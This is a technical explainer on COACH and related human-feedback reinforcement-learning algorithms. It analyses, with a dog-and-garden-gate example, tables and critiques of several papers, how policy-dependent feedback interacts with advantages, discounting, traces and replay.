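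Suppose that later in training the probabilities are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. V is now 8.9, so the long path's advantage is −2.9, and one criticism lowers its probability from 0.15 to about 0.12. The early praise still has an effect, because it raised the dog's preference for the long path. But that praise would have shrunk as the dog took the long path more often, which limits how much later criticism has to undo. In Advise, by contrast, the fifth "right" label counts as much as the first.

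### A trainer who praises everything

Some trainers are simply more generous than others. Suppose one of them adds 5 to every score. This is harmless on average, because the extra 5 does not depend on the action and can be part of v(s). The next table returns to the dog that takes the flowerbed eight times out of ten, and gives the change in its preference for the flowerbed after each possible choice:

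| Route taken | Probability | Change with exact advantage | Change with 5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowerbed | 0.8 | −0.016 | +0.034 |
| Long path | 0.1 | −0.176 | −0.376 |
| Short path | 0.1 | −0.336 | −0.536 |
| Average | | −0.064 | −0.064 |

The same 5 points per step would give an agent that maximises feedback as reward a reason to dawdle on the way home, but in COACH they cancel. The bonus can even vary from place to place, as long as it is the same for every action available in a given place. A bonus for the long path alone, perhaps because the trainer enjoys watching the dog run, would not cancel. The result also applies only to the basic update, which credits the latest action. If feedback also changes the preferences for earlier actions, a bonus later in the trip can affect choices made at the gate.

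The average hides a practical problem. With the generous trainer, the dog strengthens its bad habit on eight visits out of ten, and only the other two counteract this. If the dog happens not to try the paths for a while, it becomes even less likely to try them.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this effect in a choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. They effectively added 1 to both rewards and trained the agent with the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes much larger steps when the policy is nearly settled. At three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended up on the worse action. They proved that such an agent can keep choosing the worse action for ever. COACH uses the ordinary gradient. They proved that an agent trained this way eventually finds the better action in this problem, but found that it could stay stuck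 near the worse one for a long time.

The exact advantage is therefore better feedback than most alternatives that meet the same condition. For the natural gradient, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the value function can ensure convergence to the best policy. The paper also suggests that this may help mainly by keeping the agent from committing too early, rather than by reducing noise, the benefit researchers usually cite.

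An agent can also guard against a constant shift in the feedback by subtracting the average of the feedback it has received so far. In an example from McGill University (2023), raising every reward by 4 makes no difference to an agent that subtracts this average. The subtraction should do little harm if the trainer reports advantages, since those already average zero.

A trainer who is harsh about everything has the opposite effect. Each criticism makes the agent less likely to repeat what it just did, so it keeps trying other actions. Chung and colleagues found that this could slow learning but made it harder for the agent to get stuck. The steady group scolded a dog for a mediocre route it always took. Such scolding might therefore help a COACH agent more than the exact advantage of zero, which would leave its policy unchanged.

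### What the trainer would have to know

To report the advantage, a trainer has to judge an action by what is likely to follow from it, given how this particular agent behaves. Suppose the short path now runs past a pond, and on seven trips out of ten the dog jumps in, which reduces the value of the trip from 10 to 0. The short path is then worth only 3 to this dog. If the dog usually takes the long path, worth 6, the short path has an advantage of about −3, and an accurate trainer would have to scold the dog for taking the route they want it to learn. Most people would probably praise the dog for turning at the gate and scold it only when it jumps into the pond.

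The accurate feedback could also slow the dog's progress. The dog would learn to avoid the short path, so it would rarely pass the pond and would take a long time to learn to leave the water alone. An agent can therefore stay close to a mediocre policy even though each update is correct on average.

The trainer also has to know the agent's current policy. Real trainers can only estimate it, but some errors in the estimate don't change the average update. Suppose there is no pond, and the trainer has again only seen the dog in the flowerbed, although it has since learned to take the short path nine times out of ten. This trainer scores the long path at +6 when its true advantage is −3.6. The trainer underestimates V by 9.6, which adds 9.6 points to the feedback for every route. The dog gets +6 for the long path but +10 for the short path, which it takes nine times as often. On average, its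 preference for the long path therefore falls by 0.018 per visit, just as it would with perfect feedback.

This requires that the trainer's estimate of V not depend on the action they are judging. If the trainer sees the dog take the short path and immediately decides the dog is better than they thought, they judge only that action by a higher standard, and the errors no longer cancel.

Errors about what the agent will do next are more serious, because they affect some actions more than others. A trainer who doesn't know that the dog habitually jumps into the pond will overrate only the short path. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) examined a related problem in language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. They scored each step by how much it changed the probability of reaching a correct answer, which is its advantage, but they measured that probability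 by having a second model complete the solution.

A very capable second model could recover from almost any step, so it gave good and bad steps nearly the same score. A very weak one would also score them alike, because it would fail after almost any step. With a well-chosen second model, training needed five to six times fewer samples than training on final answers alone. Unlike a COACH agent, these learners also received a reward for correct answers, and none of their feedback came from people. Still, the result suggests that measuring the advantage under another policy can be useful, and that an expert trainer who judges a move by how they would continue from it may see too little difference between moves.

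The proof also assumes that the trainer has a consistent underlying reward, since Q is undefined without one. But MacGlashan and colleagues describe the trainer as having only a target policy, which does not determine the advantages. The dog should take the short path whether the long path is worth 1, 6 or 9.5. But if the dog takes each route a third of the time, the long path's advantage is −2.67 when that path is worth 1 and +3 when it is worth 9.5.

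*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) models a trainer who has only a target policy and gives 1 for each action that matches it and 0 for any other. Treating these numbers as a reward makes the target policy the best one. But if only the choice at the gate counts, the flowerbed and the long path are equally bad, so the long path's advantage can never be positive. To reward improvement, a trainer must also rank the wrong actions, which requires something closer to a reward function than a target policy.

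Trainers may not have stable rankings either. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined feedback from 50 people who evaluated agents in three games, and found very different scores for nearly identical behaviour at different moments. The paper presents this as strong evidence that human feedback is inconsistent. The finding counts against the assumption of a fixed reward, but a trainer with consistent values could also score the same behaviour differently if their standard of comparison changed.

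MacGlashan and colleagues also assume that the agent visits states in the proportions given by the gradient formula, which gives later visits less weight by the factor γᵗ. COACH omits this factor, as Shah and colleagues note, and weights all steps equally. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that an update without this factor need not be the gradient of any function.

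In the most extreme example, the same parameter controls the agent's choice in every state, and γ is 0, so only the first decision should matter. But a later decision contributes an update that is twice as large and in the opposite direction. Without the discount factor, the agent ends up with the worst possible policy, which earns −1 in discounted reward and −99 in total. The opposite policy would have earned +1 and +99.

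Nota and Thomas designed this example to produce a failure, and widely used policy-gradient implementations leave out the same factor. Omitting it makes no difference in the gate example, where the dog has only one decision to learn. If each state has its own parameters, the omission affects only how fast the agent learns in each state. But when states share parameters, as in a neural network, the proof applies to COACH as people use it in practice only if γ is 1.

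### Resemblance and convergence

The case for COACH combines two claims. The first is that people's feedback resembles the advantage, which only experiments with people can establish. The second is that an agent would converge if its feedback were the advantage, a mathematical result that holds whether or not people give such feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues also ran a simulation in which COACH did well with advantage feedback, but a program calculated the advantages from the agent's actual policy, so the simulation supports only the second claim.

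The two claims also depend on different parts of the advantage. The dog study suggests that trainers compare an action with the agent's usual behaviour, which is the role of V. But the convergence proof works with any v(s), so it does not need that comparison. At the gate, where the values never change, a trainer who always gave 0, 6 and 10 would satisfy the condition with policy-independent feedback. In longer tasks, Q depends on what the agent will do later, so the feedback would have to change with the policy, but not for the reason the dog study suggests.

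The comparison with usual behaviour becomes more important when trainers cannot express the size of an advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a version of COACH for neural networks in which feedback can only be −1, 0 or 1, so it gives the direction of the update but not its size. If a dog takes each route a third of the time, such a trainer gives −1 for the flowerbed and +1 for both paths, which does not distinguish between the paths. Once the dog stops using the flowerbed and takes each path half the time, V is 8. The trainer now gives −1 for the long path and +1 for the short one, so the dog can learn the difference, which it never would if the trainer kept approving of both. The convergence proof does not cover this kind of feedback, because the average feedback is no longer Q minus a quantity that is the same for every action.

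## COACH in use and under other kinds of feedback

The basic COACH update assumes that feedback arrives right after the action it refers to. People can't respond that quickly to a robot that makes thirty decisions a second, so MacGlashan and colleagues also designed Real-time COACH for live training. It adds three mechanisms for determining how strong the feedback was and which actions it was about.

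### Real-time COACH, line by line

At every time step, the agent runs through the same loop:

1. It picks an action according to its policy, carries it out and observes the new state.
2. It adds up the values of the buttons the trainer has just pressed. The sum is the feedback, f.
3. It looks up the state s and action a from d steps ago and adds them to its eligibility traces, which are fading records of past choices. Each trace has its own decay rate λ, between 0 and 1: e_λ ← λ · e_λ + ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)
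4. It updates its policy with the trace that the trainer has selected: θ ← θ + α · f · e_λ

With d = 0 and λ = 0, this is the basic update again.

Adding up button presses lets a trainer with only a few buttons express how good or bad something was. For example, a delighted trainer can press "+1" three times. If the agent makes decisions very quickly, the presses may fall in separate time steps, but their effects on the policy still add up.

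The delay, d, allows for human reaction time. People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. A robot that decides every 33 milliseconds makes between 6 and 24 more decisions in that time, so without a correction the feedback would be applied to the wrong decisions. Wang points out that reaction time is only part of the delay. An action takes time to become visible, the signal takes time to travel, and if the robot never pauses, people can't see where one action ends and the next begins.

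COACH uses traces partly because no single value of d can be right for every press. With d = 6 and λ = 0.95, an action from 0.2 seconds ago gets full credit, one from 0.8 seconds ago gets about 40%, and one from two seconds ago gets 6%. Traces also help when feedback is rare, because one press can affect a whole series of actions. In a simulation where the agent received reward or punishment only on a few tiles, COACH learned poorly with λ = 0 but reached reasonable behaviour with λ = 0.9.

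Long traces can also do harm. In a pilot study, Wang saw some enthusiastic trainers give feedback so often that learning could become unstable. Wang notes that traces can cause this when feedback gives only the sign of the advantage. The garden gate example illustrates a possible reason. If a dog takes the short path nine times out of ten and the flowerbed otherwise, the advantages are +1 and −9, which average zero. A trainer who can only press +1 or −1 gives an average of +0.8. A long trace passes this surplus back to whatever the dog did before it reached the gate, so the dog learns to seek out places where it usually earns praise.

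Real-time COACH therefore keeps several traces that fade at different rates, and the trainer chooses between them directly or by which button they press. A fast-fading trace suits frequent feedback on single actions, and a slow one suits occasional feedback on a longer stretch of behavior.

### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer gave feedback of +1, −1 or +4 with buttons on a Nintendo Wii controller. The robot's input was a coarse summary of where its camera detected two colours, the pink of a ball and the orange of a cylinder's top. The trainer could not see this summary.

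The robot learned five behaviours with the same settings:

| Behaviour | What the robot had to do |
|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when it is far away, back off when it is near |
| Hide | Back away from the ball when it is near, turn away when it is far |
| Ball following | Go to the ball |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder |
| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder |

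Each behavior took less than two minutes to teach, including the time the trainer spent checking the result. For "alternate", the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, and then taught it to do the same with the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot went back and forth between them.

For cylinder navigation, the trainer used lure training, a method from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The trainer then led the robot to the cylinder with the ball and pressed +4, which reinforced turning towards the cylinder, driving up to it and stopping. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

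The +4 button had its own trace, with λ = 0.9999. At 33 milliseconds per step, this trace still gives about 70% credit to an action from two minutes earlier, so one press could reinforce nearly everything in a session, including mistakes. A trainer would therefore want to save the button for a performance that had mostly gone well.

TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours. It tended to forget earlier lessons after learning new ones, so the trainer had to repeat them. In "alternate", training with the cylinder damaged what the robot had learned about the ball, and it drifted off course. MacGlashan and colleagues attribute these problems to TAMER treating feedback as examples of a fixed function. The next section describes a separate test they built to show this.

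The lure result is weaker evidence about how to interpret feedback. TAMER spread each button press over actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, so it had no way to reward a long sequence, while COACH had a button for that purpose. MacGlashan and colleagues write in an earlier version of their paper that they expected TAMER to fail here.

The study is also purely qualitative, with no success rates or number of attempts given. The trainer was a co-author who knew the algorithm and deliberately used differential feedback and diminishing returns. The study shows that an expert can train a real robot quickly this way, but not that a newcomer could.

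### Correcting a settled habit

*Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) uses a method closely related to COACH, but adds the feedback directly to the agent's preference for the action. COACH scales feedback by the gradient of the policy. Najar and colleagues predict that this scaling will weaken feedback when an action's probability is close to 0 or 1, making it harder for a trainer to correct the agent. They left the comparison of the two methods for future work.

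The prediction is half right. With the softmax policy described earlier, feedback f changes the preference for the action just taken by α · f · (1 − π). This change is close to zero when the agent almost always takes the action, but feedback has nearly its full effect when the agent almost never takes it. COACH divides the gradient by π, which cancels the factor that would otherwise make the change small for rare actions.

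The weakening at the other end can be severe. Suppose the dog at the garden gate has a strong habit of taking the flowerbed and splits its few remaining trips evenly between the two paths. The trainer scolds it with −5 for every trip through the flowers, and α is 0.05. The table gives the number of scoldings needed to halt the habit at 50%, ignoring any praise the dog earns on the paths:

| Initial probability of the flowerbed | Basic COACH update | Feedback added directly to the preference |
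|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13 | 6 |
| 0.99 | about 275 | 19 |
| 0.999 | about 2,680 | 28 |

Scolding a dog 2,680 times is impractical. Praise works much better here, because a single +5 for taking one of the paths has nearly its full effect. But a dog with a habit this strong takes a path only once in a thousand visits, so the trainer would have to wait a long time for a chance to praise it.

Adding feedback directly also has a drawback. Averaged over the dog's choices, the two rules make the same change if the trainer reports exact advantages, but they differ if the trainer is generally generous or harsh. The generous trainer from the previous section adds 5 to every score. If the dog takes the flowerbed eight times out of ten, the COACH update still lowers its preference for the flowerbed by an average of 0.064 per visit. The direct rule raises that preference by 0.136, more than it raises the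 preference for either path. The factor in COACH that makes a settled habit hard to correct therefore also protects the agent from a trainer who praises everything.

MacGlashan and colleagues used the direct rule on the TurtleBot, explaining that it communicates preferences to the robot more rapidly. The objection therefore doesn't apply to their robot, but the robot's success isn't evidence for the basic update either. The convergence argument carries over to the direct rule only if the feedback averages zero in each state, as exact advantages do.

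### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot depended on image features that the researchers had built by hand for two specific objects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* replaces these with a neural network that works from raw images. Neural networks usually need far more data than a person can supply by pressing a button, so most of Deep COACH's additions to the original algorithm are meant to help it learn more from each press.

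The first way to reduce how much must be learned from feedback is to train part of the system beforehand. A network learns to compress images to 100 numbers each and reconstruct them, using 10,000 images taken while the agent moves at random. This network is then frozen, and the trainer's feedback changes only a small network on top of it, with two layers of at most 30 units each.

Deep COACH also reuses old feedback, so a single button press by the trainer can change the policy many times. After each press, the agent stores a window of up to ten steps that ends with the press. At every later step, it draws 16 stored windows at random, computes an eligibility trace for each, multiplies each trace by its window's feedback, and updates the policy with the average.

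The policy changes after the agent stores a window, so Deep COACH multiplies each stored action's contribution by an importance ratio, which is the action's probability now divided by its probability when the agent took it. Without the ratio, the replayed windows would reflect how often the agent used to take each action rather than how often it takes it now.

The ratio corrects for the change in the agent's choices, but not for the change in the trainer's standard. Suppose the dog at the gate took the long path with probability 0.1 when the trainer praised it for doing so. It now takes the long path with probability 0.15 and mostly uses the short one, so the trainer criticises the long path. When the agent replays both events, the new criticism counts as −1, but the old praise counts as +1.5 because the action has become more likely. If the trainer's feedback depends on the policy, as the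 paper assumes, some of the stored feedback is out of date, and the ratio can amplify it. Advise has the same problem with early labels.

A similar problem arises with corrective feedback, where the trainer says how to change an action. D-COACH, a neural-network method of this kind, also learns from stored feedback, but unlike Deep COACH, it limits how much it stores. According to *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025), old corrections can push its policy in the wrong direction, so D-COACH keeps only a small store of recent ones, which makes it overfit to recent experience and learn less efficiently.

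The last addition is a bonus for keeping the policy's probabilities close to equal. The agent always takes its most probable action, because trainers find a random mixture of actions hard to judge. When the probabilities are nearly equal, a few presses can change which action is most probable, so the trainer sees an immediate response. This addresses the problem that Najar and colleagues predicted. In the Minecraft experiments below, the original COACH sometimes became "locked" into repeating one action, and feedback could not change this. The paper suggests that the cause may have been mapping complex images directly to a few actions, but the weakening of feedback for near-certain actions would have the same effect.

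These additions create two theoretical problems. The importance ratio assumes that the agent picks actions at random according to its policy, which Deep COACH does not do, as the paper acknowledges. Also, the policy no longer stays the same when a satisfied trainer stops pressing buttons, because replay and the bonus keep changing it at every step.

### Two tasks in Minecraft

The experiments took place in a ten-by-ten room in the video game Minecraft, with a gold block in the centre. The agent could move forward or turn left or right. It had to reach the block within 200 steps in one task and keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room in the other. The researchers compared Deep COACH with the original COACH and with Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER.

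| | Reaching the block (5 trials) | Patrolling the edge (3 trials of 500 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep COACH | Reached it consistently after a few episodes | Patrolled, with occasional lapses into the middle |
| Deep TAMER | Reached it consistently after a few episodes | Went round with frequent stops |
| COACH | Still failed in some episodes | No regular pattern |

Deep COACH needed 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 presses per task. It usually recovered from lapses after a few more updates, while Deep TAMER sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned.

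That is very little feedback for an agent that learns from images, but the trainers were two of the paper's authors, and they had tuned the settings informally over a long period. On the simpler task, Deep TAMER eventually matched Deep COACH, although it needed many presses before its behaviour changed. The gap on the patrol task could come from the advantage reading, the replayed windows, the bonus or the way each method assigns credit, since the experiment did not vary these separately.

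The paper also presents the decline in feedback during training as a sign that the feedback was policy-dependent. This is weak evidence, because most of the feedback was criticism, and even a trainer with a fixed standard criticises less as mistakes become rarer.

### The missing discount factor

A trainer's feedback may not resemble an advantage. Shah and colleagues asked how COACH behaves under three kinds of feedback. Reward feedback is the immediate reward for the action, policy feedback is 1 if the action matches the target policy and 0 if it doesn't, and advantage feedback is the exact advantage. They state in their abstract that COACH can behave suboptimally under all three, which seems to contradict the proof by MacGlashan and colleagues.

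The paper has one worked counterexample, for reward feedback. An agent starts in the middle of a row of five states. If it goes left, it earns 4 and then 10. If it goes right, it earns 10 and then nothing. With discount factor γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. Shah and colleagues point out that γ appears nowhere in COACH, which behaves as if it were 1. With γ = 0.5, the agent should go right, but COACH would learn to go left, which is worth only 9.

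The example works only if the trace does not fade. If λ is 0.5, half of the later reward of 10 counts towards the decision to go left, which brings that decision's total to 9, and COACH correctly prefers right. A trainer who knew γ could avoid this failure by setting λ to the same value. With λ = 0, the agent ignores the later reward and always goes right, which is a mistake for any γ above 0.6.

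Shah and colleagues say that COACH also converges to a poor policy with policy feedback, for the same reason, but they give no separate example. It is hard to see how such an example would work in a task that never ends. An agent that follows the target policy earns 1, the maximum, at every step, so ignoring γ doesn't change which policy is best.

The paper has no counterexample for advantage feedback either. Its section on advantage feedback cites MacGlashan and colleagues and states that COACH should converge, which conflicts with the abstract. The only real concern is the missing factor γᵗ. Nota and Thomas showed that omitting it can lead to a bad policy when states share parameters and γ is below 1.

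So the two papers are compatible. Reward feedback does not meet the condition of the original proof, and COACH as people run it leaves out a factor the proof requires. Neither problem refutes the theorem, but "convergent" is too strong a description of the algorithm in practice.

### Episodic COACH

Shah and colleagues repair the algorithm with a version called episodic COACH, or E-COACH. It counts the steps since the start of the episode and multiplies each update by γᵗ. It also sets λ to 1, so each piece of feedback credits every action since the episode began:

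e ← e + ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

θ ← θ + α · γᵗ · f · e

The proof for reward feedback groups these updates by action. Each action's total credit is the discounted sum of the feedback that follows it, which on average equals its Q-value. This makes episodic COACH equivalent to REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that learns from the total reward of whole episodes. With advantage feedback, each action's credit is on average just its own advantage, because the agent's later advantages average zero whatever it has just done.

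In both cases, the policy converges to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the policy may not be the best one nearby. The argument for policy feedback also assumes that the agent's policy has come close to the best one for collecting feedback, and shows that it is then also close to the best one for the trainer's task.

This last argument holds only if the feedback continues forever. The proof compares an agent that earns one point at every step with one that misses some of those points. But in many tasks the feedback stops when the agent reaches its goal. On the three-by-three grid with the dog, the correct route earns four points and then ends. The six-step loop through the garden also earns four points, and the dog can repeat it. With γ = 0.9, going home is worth 3.4 and looping is worth 7.0. Episodic COACH uses feedback as REINFORCE uses reward, so in such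 a task the loop scores higher on its objective.

Shah and colleagues saw no such failure in their own experiment on a ten-by-ten grid. Episodic COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback over ten runs of 150 episodes. TAMER did badly with reward feedback and had difficulty with advantage feedback. A program supplied all the feedback, and Shah and colleagues note that people do not typically give one-step rewards.

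The discount also makes episodic COACH awkward for live training. With γ = 0.99 and a decision every 33 milliseconds, feedback given ten seconds into an episode has about 5% of the effect it would have at the start, and after a minute it has practically none. A trainer would have to restart the episode constantly or choose a γ very close to 1, in which case the correction matters much less.

The choice of trace therefore affects how COACH uses feedback. Bahrpeyma classifies COACH as guidance that acts on the gradient, and TAMER as a method that replaces the reward. This classification fits COACH with short traces, where each comment applies to a recent action. With a trace that covers the whole episode, COACH learns to maximize total feedback over time. This makes no difference only if the feedback averages zero, as advantages do.

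### Newer tests and alternatives

The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) says that treating feedback as an advantage signal, as COACH does, more accurately captures how human feedback changes during learning. Newer experiments that build on COACH or cite it have mostly examined a different weakness, that feedback can be wrong.

Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, trained Deep COACH with feedback from a program that approved the optimal action and criticised all others, then flipped between 10% and 40% of that feedback. With unlimited feedback, Deep COACH still learned to balance a pole on a moving cart when 40% of the feedback was wrong, though slowly. With limited feedback, its performance fell sharply and it unlearned what it had already mastered, probably partly because it kept replaying the same incorrect feedback.

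Their remedy is to filter the feedback with a second network, which learns from a few dozen correct labels to predict the feedback for each state and action. The agent then keeps the feedback that fits the predictions best and reverses the feedback that fits worst. With this filter, the agent coped with 40% errors in the pole-balancing task and 30% in the harder task of landing a simulated spacecraft.

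However, the filter assumes that each action in each state has exactly one correct piece of feedback. If a real trainer praised the long path early on and criticised it later, the filter could classify the criticism as an error and turn it back into praise. The filter uses COACH's update but treats feedback as a label, so it would work against trainers' habit of changing their feedback as the agent improves, which COACH was designed for. Li and colleagues have not yet tested the filter with people.

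*Pref-GUIDE* handles changing standards by comparing two scores only if the same person gave them within the same five seconds, when their standard has probably not moved much. If both scores contain the same standard, it cancels out, much as v(s) cancels in the COACH update. The method uses recorded feedback from the 50 people mentioned earlier and fits a reward function to these comparisons, so the agent can keep learning after the person has left, which a COACH agent cannot do.

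With feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, the method in *Pref-GUIDE* worked better than GUIDE, an earlier method that fits a model directly to the scores. Removing the five-second limit made the results worse, as one would expect if people's standards drift. With feedback from all 50 people, however, the method did slightly worse than GUIDE in one of the three games, and only a version that pooled everyone's judgements did best in all three. *Pref-GUIDE* says COACH can reduce the effects of inconsistent feedback, but its experiments do not include COACH, so they do not show which method copes better with a trainer whose standards change.

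## What goes wrong when policy-dependent feedback is maximised as a fixed reward

Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that a score means the same thing whenever the agent receives it. If the trainer's standard changes with the agent's behaviour, an agent using these methods may average scores from different stages of training, treat weaker praise as a sign that an action has got worse, or add up scores over a whole route when the trainer meant each one as a comment on a single step. These problems can occur separately, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

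### Averaging old scores with new ones

Suppose the trainer at the garden gate reports exact advantages, and the dog changes its habits only once. At first it nearly always tramples the flowers. It tries the long path five times, scoring +6 each time, and the short path once, scoring +10. It then adopts the short path and takes it twenty more times, scoring 0 each time because that is now its usual behaviour. It also takes the long path five more times, scoring −4 each time.

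| Route | Early scores | Later scores | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long path | five of +6 | five of −4 | +10 | +1 |
| Short path | one of +10 | twenty of 0 | +10 | about 0.48 |

The short path scored 4 points more than the long path at both stages, yet the long path has the higher average. A dog that picks the route with the highest average therefore abandons the best one. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the dog took the short path mostly when the trainer's standard was high. Each further success on the short path adds another zero and lowers its average slightly.

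If the trainer keeps giving −4, two more trips bring the long path's average down to 0.17, and the dog corrects its mistake by returning to the short path. But if the trainer's feedback depends on the dog's current behaviour, the scores would move towards 0 as the long path became a habit again, because the advantage of a habitual action is zero. With scores of 0, the dog would need twelve trips to bring the long path's average below 0.48.

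An obvious remedy is to give recent scores more weight, as *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) recommends for TAMER's model of the trainer. Suppose the dog's estimate for each route starts at zero, and each new score moves it a fifth of the way towards that score. After the history in the table, the estimate is −1.37 for the long path and 0.02 for the short path, so the dog correctly keeps to the short path. But if it had strayed onto the long path three times instead of five, the long path's estimate would be 0.11 and the dog would prefer it. Recent scores can correct an action's estimate only if the agent still tries that action, and a well-trained agent rarely tries actions other than the one it prefers.

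### Faint praise that undoes a lesson

Giving recent scores more weight also makes a drop in praise more damaging. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with TAMER on the TurtleBot, in a test separate from the five behaviours described earlier. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the pink ball and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder.

The trainer first showed the robot the ball alone and rewarded it for staying with many rapid button presses, which added up to a large signal. Next, the trainer showed it the cylinder alone and trained it to move forward. When the trainer showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot then moved forward.

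TAMER treats each piece of feedback as an example of the score that an action deserves. Suppose its model predicts 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward when both objects are in view. If the trainer praises staying with a single press, which is worth 1, the model lowers its prediction for staying towards 1. Once that prediction falls below 3, moving forward has the higher score, so the praise has worked as a punishment because it was less than the model predicted. In COACH, positive feedback always makes the action more likely, because the feedback gives the direction of the change and not a target to match.

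MacGlashan and colleagues say that TAMER consistently unlearned the behaviour in this scenario, but they designed the scenario to produce the problem and don't say how many attempts they made. TAMER keeps preferring the right action as long as every alternative has a lower predicted score, so if wrong actions have earned only criticism, praise for the right one can fade almost to nothing without harm. The risk is greater when the trainer has also praised some of the alternatives, either because they were improvements at the time or, as with the robot, because they are right in a similar situation.

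Since silence leaves TAMER's model unchanged, a trainer who is satisfied with a TAMER agent does better to give no feedback than to praise it faintly. Diminishing returns is therefore safe with this algorithm only if the trainer stops giving feedback all at once instead of gradually reducing it.

### Adding up comments on single steps

TAMER considers only one step at a time. To test an agent that looks further ahead, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's feedback as TAMER does, then treats the predictions as rewards and plans with a discount factor the researchers choose. In their main task, a simulated robot had to cross a grid of 30 tiles, which took at least 19 moves, while a trainer pressed one key for +1 and another for −1. The program recalculated the value of every tile about 40 times per move. The robot therefore came close to maximising the predicted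 feedback, so poor planning would not explain a failure at the task.

When reaching the goal ended the episode, the robot did best with a low discount factor, and its performance fell sharply as the factor approached 1. Knox and Stone found that 86.6% of trainers had created positive reward cycles, so a robot with a high discount factor could collect more reward by staying away from the goal. At high discount factors, the robots that did the task well also received the most negative feedback, which fits this explanation. The same decline appeared in a second task, where a simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

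A trainer with no bias towards praise can cause a related problem. Suppose the trainer at the gate scores each trip by how much it improved on the previous one. Switching from the flowerbed to the short path earns +10, switching back earns −10, and repeating a route earns 0. The dog's total is always the value of its last trip minus the value of its first. If two dogs both start with a trip through the flowerbed, and one then always takes the short path while the other alternates between the two routes, both will have collected exactly 10 points after a thousand trips. If the task itself gives 10 points for each trip on the short path, the first dog has earned 9,990 and the second 5,000. The scores were useful feedback on individual trips, but their sum barely reflects how well the dog has behaved.

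Exact advantages are easier to add up while the agent's policy stays the same, because later advantages then average zero. But an agent learns by changing its policy. Q-learning stores totals built up under many earlier policies, and each change to these totals can change the policy, which changes the feedback and then the totals again. Shah and colleagues point out that the feedback and the policy would have to settle down together, and that the usual convergence proofs for Q-learning don't cover this. They suspect that carefully reducing the learning rate could stabilise the process, but leave the question open.

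### Three algorithms under three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues ran a simulation to see how much it matters when an algorithm gets a kind of feedback it was not built for. They used a grid of eight tiles by five, a larger version of the one in their dog study. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the other corner on the same long edge without crossing the six tiles in between. The shortest safe route takes nine moves. A program supplied one of three kinds of feedback:

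- Task feedback was an ordinary reward function, with +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a forbidden tile and 0 for anything else.
- Action feedback was the same, except that any move that matched an optimal policy also earned +1.
- Improvement feedback was the exact advantage of each move under the agent's current policy, which the program calculated from the task rewards.

The three algorithms were Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99, a simplified TAMER that applied all feedback to the latest move, and the basic COACH update without a trace. The researchers ran each of the nine combinations 99 times, capped each episode at 1,000 moves, and compared the median number of moves taken to reach the goal.

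| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Best | Could fail to learn | Poor |
| Action | Poor | Best, by a small margin | Good |
| Improvement | Poor for most of the training; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved in 100 episodes | Best |

Each algorithm performed best with the feedback that matched its assumptions, and the results show that the wrong assumption can stop an agent from learning at all. The comparison doesn't show which algorithm would work best with people, because the program calculated improvement feedback from the agent's actual policy, which favoured COACH.

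Q-learning has trouble with action feedback because an agent can earn more by looping than by reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, alternating forever between one correct step and a step back is worth about 50 points, while walking straight to the goal is worth at most 13.

TAMER's failures with improvement feedback are harder to explain. Its median run caught up with COACH after about ten episodes, so the medians alone don't show that 29% of runs timed out in every episode. Faint praise is probably not the cause. In the update rule as MacGlashan and colleagues print it, this version of TAMER adds a fifth of each score to a running total, and weak praise never lowers that total. But the total keeps old credit. In the gate example, both paths end up with the same total, so the dog would have no reason to prefer the better one. A loop can also persist, because the moves an agent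 usually makes have advantages close to zero and so barely change its totals.

The researchers don't report whether the long trace that helped COACH with task feedback in this simulation would have hurt it with the other two kinds.

Q-learning did better in Shah and colleagues' own grid experiment, where it handled advantage feedback well. But they averaged over only ten runs. If 14% of runs fail, ten runs will include no failures about 22% of the time, so the two experiments may not conflict. Shah and colleagues also trained for 150 episodes, which gave slow runs longer to recover.

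### Comparing scores within five seconds

Some recent methods keep a reward function but try to remove the trainer's changing standard before they fit it. *Pref-GUIDE*, mentioned above, does this for *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024). In *GUIDE*, trainers scored an agent continuously by moving a mouse pointer over a scale, while a neural network learned to predict the scores so that it could take over when the trainer left. Zhang and colleagues assume that each action in each state has one score, H(s,a) = f, even though they write that people's criteria often change during training. If similar behaviour earned +6 early on and −4 later, the network will tend to predict something in between, which is the averaging problem again.

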